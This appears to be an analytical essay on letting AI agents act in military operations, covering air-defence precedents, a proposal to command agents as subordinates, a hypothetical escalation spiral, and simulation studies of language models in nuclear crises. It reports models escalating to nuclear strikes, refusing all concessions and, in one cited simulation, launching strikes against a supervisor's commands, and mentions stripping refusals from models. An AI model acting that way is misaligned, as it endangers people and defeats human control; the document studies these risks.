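Armed forces have used automatic air defences such as Patriot and Aegis for decades. These systems are the best precedent for letting agents act, but they differ from an agent that plans or directs a wider operation.

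| | Missile defence | Agent directing a wider operation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Shoot down objects heading for a ship or base | Work out how to achieve a commander's aim |
| Threat | Speed, height and path that engineers have studied | May be new, or hidden among civilians |
| Operator's control | Can switch off the automatic mode | May not notice a problem until the agent has sent orders |
| Cost of waiting | Possibly the ship | Often a delay or a lost opportunity |

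Even these narrow systems make deadly mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the British jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had little time to question the classification.

The precedent therefore supports agents with similarly narrow and urgent jobs. A cyber agent that disconnects an infected computer within a second fits quite well, because an operator can reconnect the computer if the agent was wrong. An agent that picks buildings to bomb doesn't fit, since the buildings will usually still be there in an hour. A mobile launcher about to fire is a harder case. Attacking it can be as urgent as shooting down its missile, but the agent first has to tell the launcher apart from ordinary trucks.

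### Treating agents as subordinates

Some officers want to go beyond narrow defences. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer giving his own views, proposes that the Pentagon organise agents as subordinates under human commanders. He bases this on "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it, even when they are cut off from the commander.

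Nichols wants commanders to qualify agents for one task at a time, much as armies certify soldiers. He points to METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who saw only an average score would miss both results.

He also wants units to run models on their own hardware, because an enemy can cut the link to a supplier's data centre and a contract dispute can leave them without a model. Units could use smaller models, including Chinese ones, where losing them would be acceptable. Engineers would remove refusals that interfere with a mission, and officials would then retest the model.

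The commander would be accountable for everything the agents did, including orders that no person wrote and that one agent gave another. Nichols accepts that nobody can punish an agent the way they could punish a soldier.

His evidence is limited. Since 2023 he has run agents in his basement that look for underpriced AI hardware, and when they fail he loses his own money. He acknowledges that this experience doesn't translate directly to a fight. He therefore proposes a year of pilots, in which about six officers would each command a unit of ten people and many agents. The pilots would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of "kinetic force", meaning physical attacks.

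Qualifying agents task by task is sensible because their abilities are uneven. It is less useful when an agent is out of contact, because the agent may meet a situation nobody tested while its commander can't correct it. Holding commanders responsible gives them a reason to delegate carefully, but it doesn't help them stop an agent they can't reach. Agents that share a model can also fail together, as Nichols recognises.

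The limit on physical force removes the most obvious danger, but cyber operations can also escalate a conflict. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may not be able to tell whether the agent is spying or preparing an attack.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is setting up a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component.

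The published plans for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command give AI agents no authority. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that gives the command the mission of working with the armed forces and industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The Pentagon wants Congress to grant the command "acquisition and service-like authorities", which concern how people buy equipment and organise forces. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, but the memo describes no delegation to software.

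The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Senators have drafted plans for a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to DefenseScoop, it would have special powers to test equipment and limited powers to buy it.

The command could still indirectly increase delegation. If it buys drones far faster than the services can train operators, each operator will have to direct more drones, and software will have to make more of the small decisions.

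### How a crisis could outrun its leaders

Suppose rival northern and southern navies each have an agent that controls the readiness of their ships. A faulty sensor signals to the northern agent that a submarine is near. The agent moves two ships and switches on their targeting radars. The southern agent detects the radars, treats them as preparation for an attack and sends aircraft. The northern agent detects the approaching aircraft, which seem to confirm that the submarine was real. The confrontation has escalated even though nobody decided to start a fight and each agent acted as a cautious officer might.

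Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side reacts. If every response is 20% stronger than the move before it, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original move (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). With responses that are each 20% weaker, the tenth is about a tenth as strong (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), and the crisis fades. Real crises are far less regular, but the example shows why cautious settings matter even for an agent that never fires a weapon.

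Speed determines whether anyone has time to interrupt, though it doesn't change these ratios. If human staffs take three hours over each response, ten responses take 30 hours, and the two governments have time to call each other. If agents take 30 seconds, ten responses take five minutes. A leader first briefed after twenty minutes would be hearing about the start of an exchange already forty responses long.

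Financial markets have had a similar problem. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive US share prices down by more than 5% within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, but nobody can impose such a pause on two hostile armed forces.

One side can still slow the exchange alone. If only the southern navy requires human approval, and its staff take three hours each time, ten alternating responses take about 15 hours instead of five minutes. The southern navy takes a risk by waiting, because the northern agent might attack instead of just reacting. It could reduce that risk by letting its missile defences fire automatically while still requiring approval for moves that an opponent might mistake for an attack. Shooting down an incoming missile also gives the other side less reason to escalate than sending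 aircraft towards its ships does.

In its new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions under human control, which makes it more important to decide which actions need approval. An order to turn on a radar may seem too minor to need an officer's attention, but an opponent could see it as the start of an attack.

### Early simulations

Nobody has observed a real crisis between AI agents, so researchers have studied simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight fictional countries and had one language model play all of them in each simulation, for 14 turns that each represented a day. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The models could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks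 to a nuclear attack.

All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. One of the five, GPT-4-Base, lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it was a poor guide to how commercial models behave.

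That study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both groups advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. After their first recommendations, they were told that an American autonomous weapon had malfunctioned and killed members of China's maritime militia. Each language model setup played 80 simulated games.

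The models chose many actions about as often as the experts did. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend using the AI weapon for automated targeting.

The models were worse at imitating disagreement. When they simulated a team's discussion, the players agreed with each other in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A commander who asked one of these models to argue several sides of a plan might have got the same view each time.

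Instructions could also have unexpected effects. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed three priorities: protecting American personnel, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. Perhaps it gave most weight to protecting personnel because that came first. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a warning about what to test.

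### Payne's nuclear-crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from the announcement.

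The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as an alert | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to attack cities or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

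At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95% of the games. The levels from there upward include two kinds of threat, so a few of those games may not have involved an actual strike. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats.

The models also rarely backed down. None chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

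Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. In games without one, it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. In games with deadlines, it typically threatened to attack cities, and it won 75% of them. A test without time pressure would have made the model look much more restrained. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, some of which threatened the player's country with destruction, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

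Payne's game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one, and only that model knew the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, while Gemini's one full nuclear war was deliberate. The accidents are probably the part of the game most like the example of the two navies, because the opponent sees a hostile move without knowing it was a mistake.

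### How the rules affected the results

Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action each turn usually gained territory, which decided who won. The rules tracked military losses but not civilian deaths. In one scenario, the players read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Taken literally, this gave a model a strong reason to strike. A real president might hesitate because advisers doubted the intelligence or because their own family might die.

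Models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules don't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and reached the level of threatening cities within 16 turns.

A newer study shows how much the form of the test matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose an action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers come from CSIS and Scale AI, which builds the Thunderforge planning system. They varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

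GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and this rate is lower partly because a single question gives a model fewer chances to strike than a long game does. A constant 2% chance per turn would lead to at least one strike in about 27% of 16-turn games. But GPT-5.2 struck at least once in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, so the deadlines, the rules and the opponent's moves probably explain much of the remaining difference. Single questions can therefore miss how a crisis builds up, and a game can exaggerate the danger by rewarding aggression.

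Jensen and colleagues' format was also limited because it offered no option to consult allies or ask for more information and included no human answers for comparison. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. It suggests that models escalate partly because they learned from books about threats and resolve, while people have written much less about backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested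 it by training a model on different texts.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also finds that such games offer little insight into real escalation. Both criticisms are strong against using the games to predict a war between human leaders, but weaker against using them to decide whether to let an agent act, because a commander making that decision needs to know how the model itself behaves.

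### A head of state and an agent on a staff

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over nuclear use, so a model playing a president is in a role that those states don't plan to give it. An agent on a military staff would have a smaller role, perhaps ranking responses to a border incident, moving a drone or raising a unit's alert level, and a good record in these tasks wouldn't depend on winning a war.

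The simulations are still relevant to that role, especially where the models' advice was unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that the next run might contradict it. A staff could ask several times and show the commander the disagreement, but even a consistent answer might be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

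The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but only 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. But a staff that used such a model to predict an opponent's next move might overestimate the danger and recommend a stronger response.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes a simulation in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. A staff agent without launch permission couldn't do this, but it could still escalate a crisis through smaller actions, such as moving ships or changing what its commander sees.

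A more useful experiment would give two opposing agents the permissions of real staff jobs and put officers in charge of them. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a step in this direction, a game in which people faced an AI-powered adversary in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. Its five turns covered about 24 hours. To test the danger from speed, researchers would also need to let the agents act between the officers' decisions and count how often the officers noticed escalation in time to stop it.
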